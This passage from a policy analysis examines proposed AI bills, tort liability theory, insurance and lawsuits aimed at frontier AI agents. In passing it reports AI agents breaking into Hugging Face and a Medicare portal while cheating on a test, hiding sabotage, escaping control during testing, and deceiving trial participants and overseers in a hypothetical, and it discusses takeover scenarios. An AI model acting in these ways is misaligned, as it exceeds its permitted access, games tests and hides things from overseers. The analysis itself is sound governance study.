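The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. Covering internal use would close a large gap, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and it was still waiting for a committee hearing in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

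The bill's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, with much the same damage threshold and listed causes as in SB 53. Read literally, the definition doesn't require a disaster to be about to happen, so the secretary could find that the agent with mixed results presents such a risk today, before it has done anything. A court might still decide that "imminent" requires more.

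The procedure is quick. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. Before the final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. After that, a federal court in Washington can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

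A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. This is a weakness if the doubt is about alignment. After four months of suspension, the agent would have done nothing new to alarm anyone, and the secretary would have to argue again that the risk was imminent, even though the doubts might be as serious as on the first day.

Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). One violation lasting 135 days would cost $1.35 billion, again less than the $3 billion gain in the earlier example. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives may fear prosecution far more than a fine on the company.

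Less urgent doubts would go to independent verification organisations, which are government-licensed private auditors that the largest developers would have to hire. They would assess whether a developer's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a sensible test for an agent of doubtful alignment, but an auditor that found the precautions inadequate couldn't block the model. If it judged the risk imminent, it would have to refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours.

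Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that the government would hear about many more small failures without gaining a power to act on them. The bill would count any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, whereas SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury.

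Trahan has been reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The reported changes would produce more evidence about the agent in the example but would not make it easier to stop.

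Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to block or withdraw an AI system, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would also have to be near-term, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Hidden sabotage in a few simulations probably wouldn't show a near-term risk of 50 casualties.

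Requiring the government to go before a judge has an advantage after the Fable 5 dispute, because the government would have to present evidence and the developer could respond to it. But the government would also bear the burden of proof on a question that even the developer can't settle.

Amodei's outline of 30 November is considerably stricter than his company's bill. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests, and risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match, the rules could stop its training or use. The developer would then have to show progress on safety, and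 officials wouldn't have to prove that harm was near. Much depends on where lawmakers set the limits, and on whether a few cases of hidden sabotage would mean safeguards were inadequate.

The outline's waiting period would do less about this agent. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that regulators could extend it, which would help if the doubts persisted. But the waiting period restricts only the building of successors, so the agent could still work for customers during those months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that the wait is too short even for its intended purpose, and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically.

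Charlie Bullock of LawAI, also quoted in Common Dreams (2026), agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but points out that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only the bill, which does little of what the essay recommends. He expects the company to keep opposing strong legislation, but says it could prove him wrong by supporting a bill that follows the essay.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Like the ban that Cohen and his colleagues propose, it would apply regardless of how well an individual agent performs in tests. However, an agent that is already finished and falls short of superintelligence might stay in use, and the pause could last a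 few months or many years.

Other proposals would let an agent be released or keep running by default. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* would let a cabinet secretary order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises another framework, under which a federal testing centre would have to examine each frontier model before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. American drug law had a similar default before 1962. The default may decide the outcome for an agent whose alignment is hard to test, because the tests are likely to be unfinished or inconclusive at the deadline.

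### Regulatory capture

An official who can block an agent can also clear it, and developers have billions of dollars at stake in the decision. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think Amodei's proposal is prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. They argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so companies could keep acting dangerously with an official "stamp of approval". A worthless approval would lead everybody to think deployment was safer, although the risk would be unchanged.

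*Fable's Return and Fallout* raises a different worry, that regulators would approve only a few models, which would favour the companies that know how to satisfy them. (The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, which was involved in the Fable 5 dispute.) Experts are also scarce. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and her co-authors, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California agency that receives reports under SB 53. Such moves mean that regulators and developers will often be former colleagues, though they don't show that money influenced anyone's judgement.

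The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, would report on this every year. The government would revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate precautions, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had not fixed it. The heaviest duties would fall only on very large companies, which reduces the danger of shutting out small ones. Even so, each developer would hire its own auditor, and people harmed by a model could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Losing a licence is a strong penalty, but it might not come until an agent's behaviour had shown that the audit was wrong.

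Supporters of regulation can also reply that the present arrangement has a worse conflict of interest. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it interpreted its own rule using tests it had chosen. Even a partly captured regulator would be at least as independent as that. This reply is persuasive unless customers, courts and other governments treat official approval as proof of safety, in which case a captured regulator could leave people less careful than they would be with no regulator.

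Officials may also use their powers against a company for political reasons. Bove reports that before the Fable 5 order, the Defense Department had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Nothing shows that the later order was retaliation, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when an order comes without stated evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give reasons in writing, show the developer the information behind an order and publish every final order with any necessary redactions. These rules would protect less against regulatory capture, because the secretary would have to publish orders that block a model but not decisions to leave one alone.

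## Liability as a deterrent in theory

Liability rules let anyone an agent injures sue its developer, and the prospect of paying damages should make the developer careful before anyone is injured. No official has to decide in advance which agents are too dangerous. The rules belong mostly to tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

A developer and its customer can agree on a price that suits them both without either having a financial reason to count the harm to other people. Making the developer pay damages gives it that reason. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $8 million and do an expected $10 million of harm to outsiders, and that $4 million of extra testing would halve this harm. A developer that never pays for harm skips the tests and keeps the $8 million. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful it was. It would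 expect to lose $2 million by deploying without the tests and $1 million by deploying with them, so it doesn't deploy. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If running the tests counts as reasonable care, it runs them, owes nothing and deploys at a profit of $4 million, even though the agent still does an expected $5 million of harm.

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Negligence, the more common liability rule, controls only how carefully they do it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Deciding whether to deploy an agent of doubtful alignment is like deciding whether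 to make the trip, so negligence law mostly leaves that decision to the developer.

### What a claimant must prove

Whichever rule applies, the claimant has to show an injury and trace it to the defendant. The rest of the case differs.

| Form of liability | What else the claimant must prove | The difficulty with a doubtful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and reasonable care would have prevented the injury | The claimant has to identify a precaution that would have worked |
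| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The injury came from an uncommon activity that is very risky even when everyone is careful | A judge must first agree that deploying such agents is an activity of this kind |
| Product liability | The agent is a commercially sold product with a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings | For a design defect, there must have been a reasonable safer design |

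Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting and keeping a pet tiger. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that American courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that it covers. Product liability is strict in name, but arguments about whether a safer design was reasonable closely resemble arguments about reasonable care. Product liability also doesn't cover an agent that a developer builds only for its own use.

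A developer can't escape a negligence claim just by showing that its rivals take the same risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo, and the court knew that one would have helped. That reasoning is harder to apply to a capable AI agent, because nobody knows which precaution would make it safe, and courts don't normally count refraining from deployment as a precaution. The threat of a negligence claim can also discourage a developer from investigating its agent, because a record of doubts would help a future claimant.

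### Why the prospect of damages may deter too little

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses defendants who can't pay for all the harm they may cause. Someone who owns $30,000 stands to lose the same amount whether an accident causes $30,000 of harm or $100,000.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has $200 billion in assets and would gain $3 billion by deploying an agent now instead of waiting. It believes there is a 2% chance that the agent will do $1 trillion of harm, and a 50% chance that a court would then hold it liable. If it could pay in full, its expected liability would be

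2% × 50% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

and it would wait. But it can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only

2% × 50% × $200 billion = $2 billion

and it deploys. The asset limit alone reverses the decision. To be deterred, this developer would need more than $300 billion to lose.

Larger awards don't solve the problem. Doubling the award to $2 trillion would offset the 50% chance of escaping liability, but the developer still has only $200 billion. A precaution that would limit the catastrophe to $300 billion also saves the developer nothing in damages, because the smaller catastrophe would still bankrupt it.

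Shavell finds that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of catastrophe for $1.5 billion. Under strict liability, it wouldn't do so, because the measure would save it only $1 billion in expected damages. Under negligence, if courts regarded the measure as reasonable care, taking it would remove the full $2 billion in expected damages. The developer would then take the precaution and deploy an agent with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm.

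If AI permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, as in Carlsmith's fifth premise, no court could award or enforce damages. The threat of damages for a disaster of that kind therefore deters no developer, however rich.

The 50% in the example allows for the difficulty of proving causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login is stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. One company may also have trained the model, a second adapted it and a third sold it. Many American states let a claimant collect the full award from any one of several responsible companies, which helps if one of them is bankrupt. But in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil estimates that this rule raises the largest harm that companies could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

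Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most cases settle before a court clarifies the law. A developer could replace an agent of doubtful alignment several times before learning how much the developer owed for the first version. The threat of long litigation influences companies, as van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge, but it gives them little guidance about which precautions courts will expect.

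Like other penalties, damages restrain overconfident developers the least, a problem that van der Merwe and colleagues compare to the winner's curse. If the developer in the example put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, it would calculate an expected liability of only $1 billion, even if it had unlimited assets.

### Charging for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible, so he wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He would apply strict liability to the training and deployment of AI systems that people can't reliably predict or control. If such a system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have done far more, the court would add punitive damages, which are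 payments beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer had run. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rose with their systems' dangerous capabilities.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. Ordinary damages would be $10 million, a trivial sum for a large developer. But suppose a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants, so each receives another $20 million.

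If the jury agreed with the developer in the earlier example that the risk was 2%, the punitive damages would be $20 billion, which the company could pay. It already expects to pay $2 billion for the catastrophe itself, so a more than 5% chance of such an award would make it wait. With such an award, a misaligned agent that harmed only 100 people would cost its developer far more than the gain from deploying early.

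How well this works depends on how likely a near miss is. Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each claimant

punitive damages = *N* × (*L* / *T*) × (*e* / *E*)

*N* is the expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate. *L* is the claimant's own loss, and *T* is the expected total compensable loss from deploying the system. The last fraction measures how much precautions against this claimant's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, compared with the average for all compensable injuries. This fraction makes an award larger when the accident came from the same flaw that might cause a catastrophe. Without it, developers could profit by preventing small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk.

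Weil suggests that juries could use the loss that actually occurred for *T*, but that shortcut would weaken the scheme. If the drug-trial accident had only a 10% chance of happening and no other compensable harm was likely, the expected loss at deployment was $1 million rather than $10 million. The formula would then multiply the $20 billion award by ten, to $200 billion, so that the developer's average bill matched the risk it took. With the shortcut, the award stays at $20 billion and the developer expects to pay only $2 billion. However, the full $200 billion is everything the developer owns. If near misses have less than a 10% chance of happening, the correct award is more than the developer can pay, and the judgment-proof problem returns.

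Weil accepts that his scheme deters too little if developers expect few near misses. An agent that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, as Carlsmith fears, would cause very few. Weil replies that some misaligned agents will have short-term or narrow goals and won't care about being caught later, while others may attempt a takeover too early because they expect retraining to change their goals. The Hugging Face break-in, in which agents did limited damage while trying to cheat on a test, is roughly the kind of case he means, but it doesn't show that more capable agents would give themselves away so easily.

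American law is also an obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and dislike awards that are a high multiple of the victims' losses. In Weil's drug trial the multiple is 200. He thinks courts are unlikely to change these rules on their own, and he would prefer legislation, which could also make developers' liability clear before the first accident.

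### Insurance as a second opinion

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to counter developers' overconfidence. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so a developer would have to persuade somebody more cautious than itself that the risk is low. Shavell's analysis shows why the insurance would have to be compulsory. A developer with $200 billion in assets that insured itself against $1 trillion of harm would spend four-fifths of its premium on covering losses that it would never have borne without insurance.

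Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. Otherwise, Shavell concludes, full cover can make things worse, because a company whose own assets are no longer at risk has less reason to take care. An insurer could check that a developer monitors its agents and restricts their access to sensitive systems, but it has no better way than the developer to find out whether an agent is hiding its objectives. It would also charge only for claims it expected to pay, so if it expected few near misses, it would charge little to cover punitive damages.

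Another difficulty is that insurers may not offer enough cover. Weil said in the interview that policies tended to be capped at about $10 billion. If the law required $1 trillion of cover and no insurer would provide it, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could deploy. Shavell's objection to minimum-asset rules would then apply, since they exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. The developer in the example could pay the expected harm of $20 billion ten times over. Whether excluding such a developer is reasonable depends on how much weight society gives to the worst case.

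Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses could hurt the people it should protect by making it more expensive to insure against injury.

### Tort law or regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. A regulator can require precautions before anyone is hurt, even from a company that sees no danger. It can also deal with harms such as election interference, for which no individual has a clear claim. They would use tort law to fill the gap until strong regulation exists and to support it afterwards. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and they can require more care than the rule does. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

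Weil argues for the reverse order, because regulators can require only the precautions they know about, and no known set of rules would make a highly capable AI system safe. A developer that has to pay for harm regardless of its precautions has a reason to invent better ones, or to wait six months for them. He therefore rejects the model of American nuclear law, which since 1957 has combined compulsory insurance with a limit on operators' liability. In his view, such a limit suits an industry that regulators know how to make safe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, views the nuclear precedent more favourably, but sees clear liability and compulsory insurance as helping future regulators rather than replacing them.

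Weil argues that every AI policy needs at least an implicit estimate of the danger, and that a regulator must also know what to do about it. Legislators could pass his scheme, which charges developers for risk, even if they disagreed completely about the chance of catastrophe. Developers and insurers would make their own estimates, and a jury would later make one for a particular system, after hearing experts and learning how the system failed. Juries could be far off in individual cases as long as they weren't biased overall, because developers would respond to the award they expected on average.

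This reply is convincing for awards that a developer can pay, but less so for enormous ones. If a jury was equally likely to award nothing or $400 billion, the average award would be $200 billion, but a developer with only $200 billion would expect to pay $100 billion. Weil also wants juries to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at deployment, which limits how much they may infer from the failure itself. Someone still has to decide how much insurance to require, which means estimating the worst plausible harm, though not its probability.

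Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that either liability or regulation can be the better method, and that using both is generally better than relying on one.

Weil would add other policies where tort law can't reach. Without a treaty, a foreign court may not enforce an American judgment, and private lawsuits would be much less effective if a government took over AI development. Courts also wouldn't hold a developer liable for making its rivals hurry. If one company published a model that helped others catch up, and a competitor responded by deploying a dangerous agent too soon, only the competitor would face a claim.

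## Liability law and insurance as they stand

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to make money, and it breaks into a bakery's bank account and takes $200,000. Van der Merwe and colleagues use a similar example, in which neither the user nor the developer wanted the theft but the developer could arguably have foreseen it. The bakery never bought the agent or agreed to any terms, so it would have to rely mainly on tort law.

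### What American law offers a stranger

The bakery's obvious claim is negligence. Courts usually reject a negligence claim if the injury was unforeseeable, but it is generally enough that harm of roughly that kind was foreseeable, even if the developer didn't predict the particular theft. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges apply this test flexibly and sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. A developer could have argued more convincingly in 2024 that such harm was unforeseeable than it can after the incidents of 2026.

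California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial harm. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove away their customers, because the leak hadn't injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The bakery could argue that its case is different because the agent took the bakery's own money. A company that spent weeks checking its servers after a break-in would find it harder to recover the cost.

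It is unclear whether software counts as a product under product liability law. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on this, and the most common answer seemed to be no, unless the software was part of a physical product. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot app Character.AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Other judges don't have to follow this early ruling by a trial court.

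If agents count as products, the bakery may not need to have bought one to sue, since California has let injured bystanders bring product claims since 1969. But product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it suits a pedestrian hit by a car better than a company whose account has been emptied.

Developers' own promises may help people who sue them. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts look at reasonable practice when deciding what counts as negligence. If most frontier developers test agents for misalignment before using them internally, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

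### The chatbot cases

The leading cases concern conversations with chatbots rather than agents acting independently. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbots, killed himself. In January 2026 she settled with the company, its two founders and Google. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

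*Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that the court papers did not disclose the terms of the settlement. Other developers therefore got no figure for estimating their own liability, and the case ended before a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still some way from that point. The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, sued on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies causing the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, it blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT and says he broke its terms of service. That last argument would not work against the bakery, which never accepted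 any terms.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift thought the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), and OpenAI's most capable models had changed several times since the suit began.

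One of the coordinated cases involves a victim who wasn't the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to let the state suit halt the federal one, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) describes similar claims by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University and by a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him.

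In each of these cases OpenAI can argue that a person's choice to commit violence, rather than the chatbot, caused the harm. A developer can't argue this if its agent breaks into a bank account by itself. But tort law plainly covers the deaths, whereas most of the known harm from agents so far has been unauthorised access and the cost of dealing with it.

### Suits over the agent incidents

The nonprofit campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) brought the first suit over the Hugging Face break-in, suing OpenAI on 29 September 2026. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission and to order changes to OpenAI's development practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

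LASST wasn't hacked, but it says it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that the group is suing on this ground under California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as a basis for such a suit in 2023. However, private claimants can't win damages under that law, only court orders and the return of money or property.

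Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach, is not a party to the lawsuit. If it wanted damages, it could try federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, which let a computer's owner sue. The federal law requires intentional access without authorisation and, in most civil cases, losses of at least $5,000. The agents had no permission, but the intent must be that of a person or company, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have decided to attack Hugging Face. A court would have to treat the agents' actions as the company's own or find that the company knew enough about them. LASST alleges such knowledge, according to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026).

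A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, but the damages might be small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets and reported no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or packages, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company could probably show what it spent on investigation and repair, but it would then have to persuade a court that negligence law covers those costs.

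Intent is harder to establish in a criminal case, because prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal, the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. A company that kept running agents in the same way after learning that they broke into other systems would be easier to prosecute than one that was careless the first time. To claim compensation, Australia would also have to show a measurable loss, and the Medicare breach did little damage.

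On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that don't depend on one victim's losses. In California, public nuisance means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his point that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would make it hard for the company to call one unforeseeable. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

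According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. Not all the incidents were successful attacks, and the allegations remain unproven. If the figures are right, private claimants would have had no public report to start from in about two-thirds of the cases.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two companies named, the total would be $400,000. If it counted 17,600 violations by each, roughly the number of actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed, the total would be $88 million. Each company would need 600,000 violations for the total to reach the $3 billion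 that the developer in the earlier examples gains by not waiting.

The other remedies could hurt OpenAI more. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Such an order could cover testing and internal deployment, which most rules about public release don't cover.

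Florida has asked for something still closer to a licence. In June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's alleged harms to the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sought up to $10,000 per violation on grounds including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. After the agent incidents, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). If a court granted the injunction, OpenAI would need outside approval of its guardrails before it could finish building an agent of doubtful alignment, which no American statute in force requires.

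Public nuisance claims have succeeded in California, but slowly. Local governments there sued paint manufacturers in 2000 for promoting lead paint, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, by contrast, reversed a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. A temporary injunction can come much sooner than a final judgment, but a judge may hesitate to supervise AI research based on evidence not yet tested at trial.

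### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still arguing over that question. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants will have to rely on older law for the time being.

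Under the directive, a claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A court will also presume a defect if the company doesn't hand over evidence it was ordered to disclose. The developer remains liable for defects that appear after the sale because of its updates, or because the system kept learning under its control. These rules should help people injured by an agent whose workings only the developer can study.

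The directive wouldn't help the bakery, because companies can't claim under it. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the baker couldn't recover money stolen from a personal account either. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack would also fall outside it, because OpenAI never put that model on the market.

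The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, though countries can limit it. A developer might use this defence for an agent that hid its objectives from every known test, which is the case that worries Carlsmith most. The claimant could answer that researchers had known for years that agents might deceive their testers, but a court would have to decide whether knowing about the general danger counts as being able to discover the defect.

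A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people and companies bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a developer's fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The bakery's claim in Europe would therefore depend on the national law of the country whose courts heard it.

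### What insurers will cover

Insurers have started to treat AI as a risk to exclude from ordinary policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses for general business policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has offered policies of up to $50 million for losses caused by AI agents. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower.

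| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Maximum cover offered for agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 (disputed) |
| $1 billion | Damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53 |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors over pirated books |
| $1 trillion | Damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise |

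These limits are adequate for the bakery and for every agent incident described so far. They cover almost none of the harm in Carlsmith's argument, since even the higher figure for OpenAI is 0.03% of $1 trillion. A large developer can pay far more than its insurer, as Anthropic's settlement shows, but when it covers its own losses, no outside company with money at stake checks its estimate of the risk.

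Insurers have a particular reason to keep coverage limits low for agents, because one flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers in the same week. Car accidents, by contrast, mostly happen independently, so premiums from careful drivers pay for the crashes of others. Exclusions may restrain the businesses that use agents more than they restrain developers, because a hospital or a bank that can't insure an agent may decide not to give it much authority. That would somewhat slow deployment by customers without affecting a developer's internal use.

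### Proposals to widen liability or limit it

New Jersey's bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that the bill passed its first committee in October and moved to a second. It would avoid the dispute over reasonable precautions that makes negligence claims against developers so difficult. But it imposes strict liability only for injury "to a user", so it would not cover the third parties whom a misaligned agent is most likely to harm.

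The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. A House Democrat also published a draft in October that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules and for the government to have the power to halt dangerous deployments.

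*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) argues for limits on liability, on the grounds that innovative technologies have often flourished because something reduced their exposure to lawsuits. Its examples are COVID vaccines, mobile phone towers and SpaceX's rocket launches. The rocket launches are a weaker precedent than they seem, because the company needs a licence before it can launch and somebody still pays the victims. American law requires launch companies to insure against injuries to third parties up to a set amount, and the government may pay for losses above it.

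Legislatures can also offer protection from liability as a reward for good behaviour. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some claims over tools used by professionals if they published details of how their models work. An early version of California's SB 813 offered a legal defence to developers that passed private certification. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may let regulatory compliance protect a developer from liability, but urge them to be careful.

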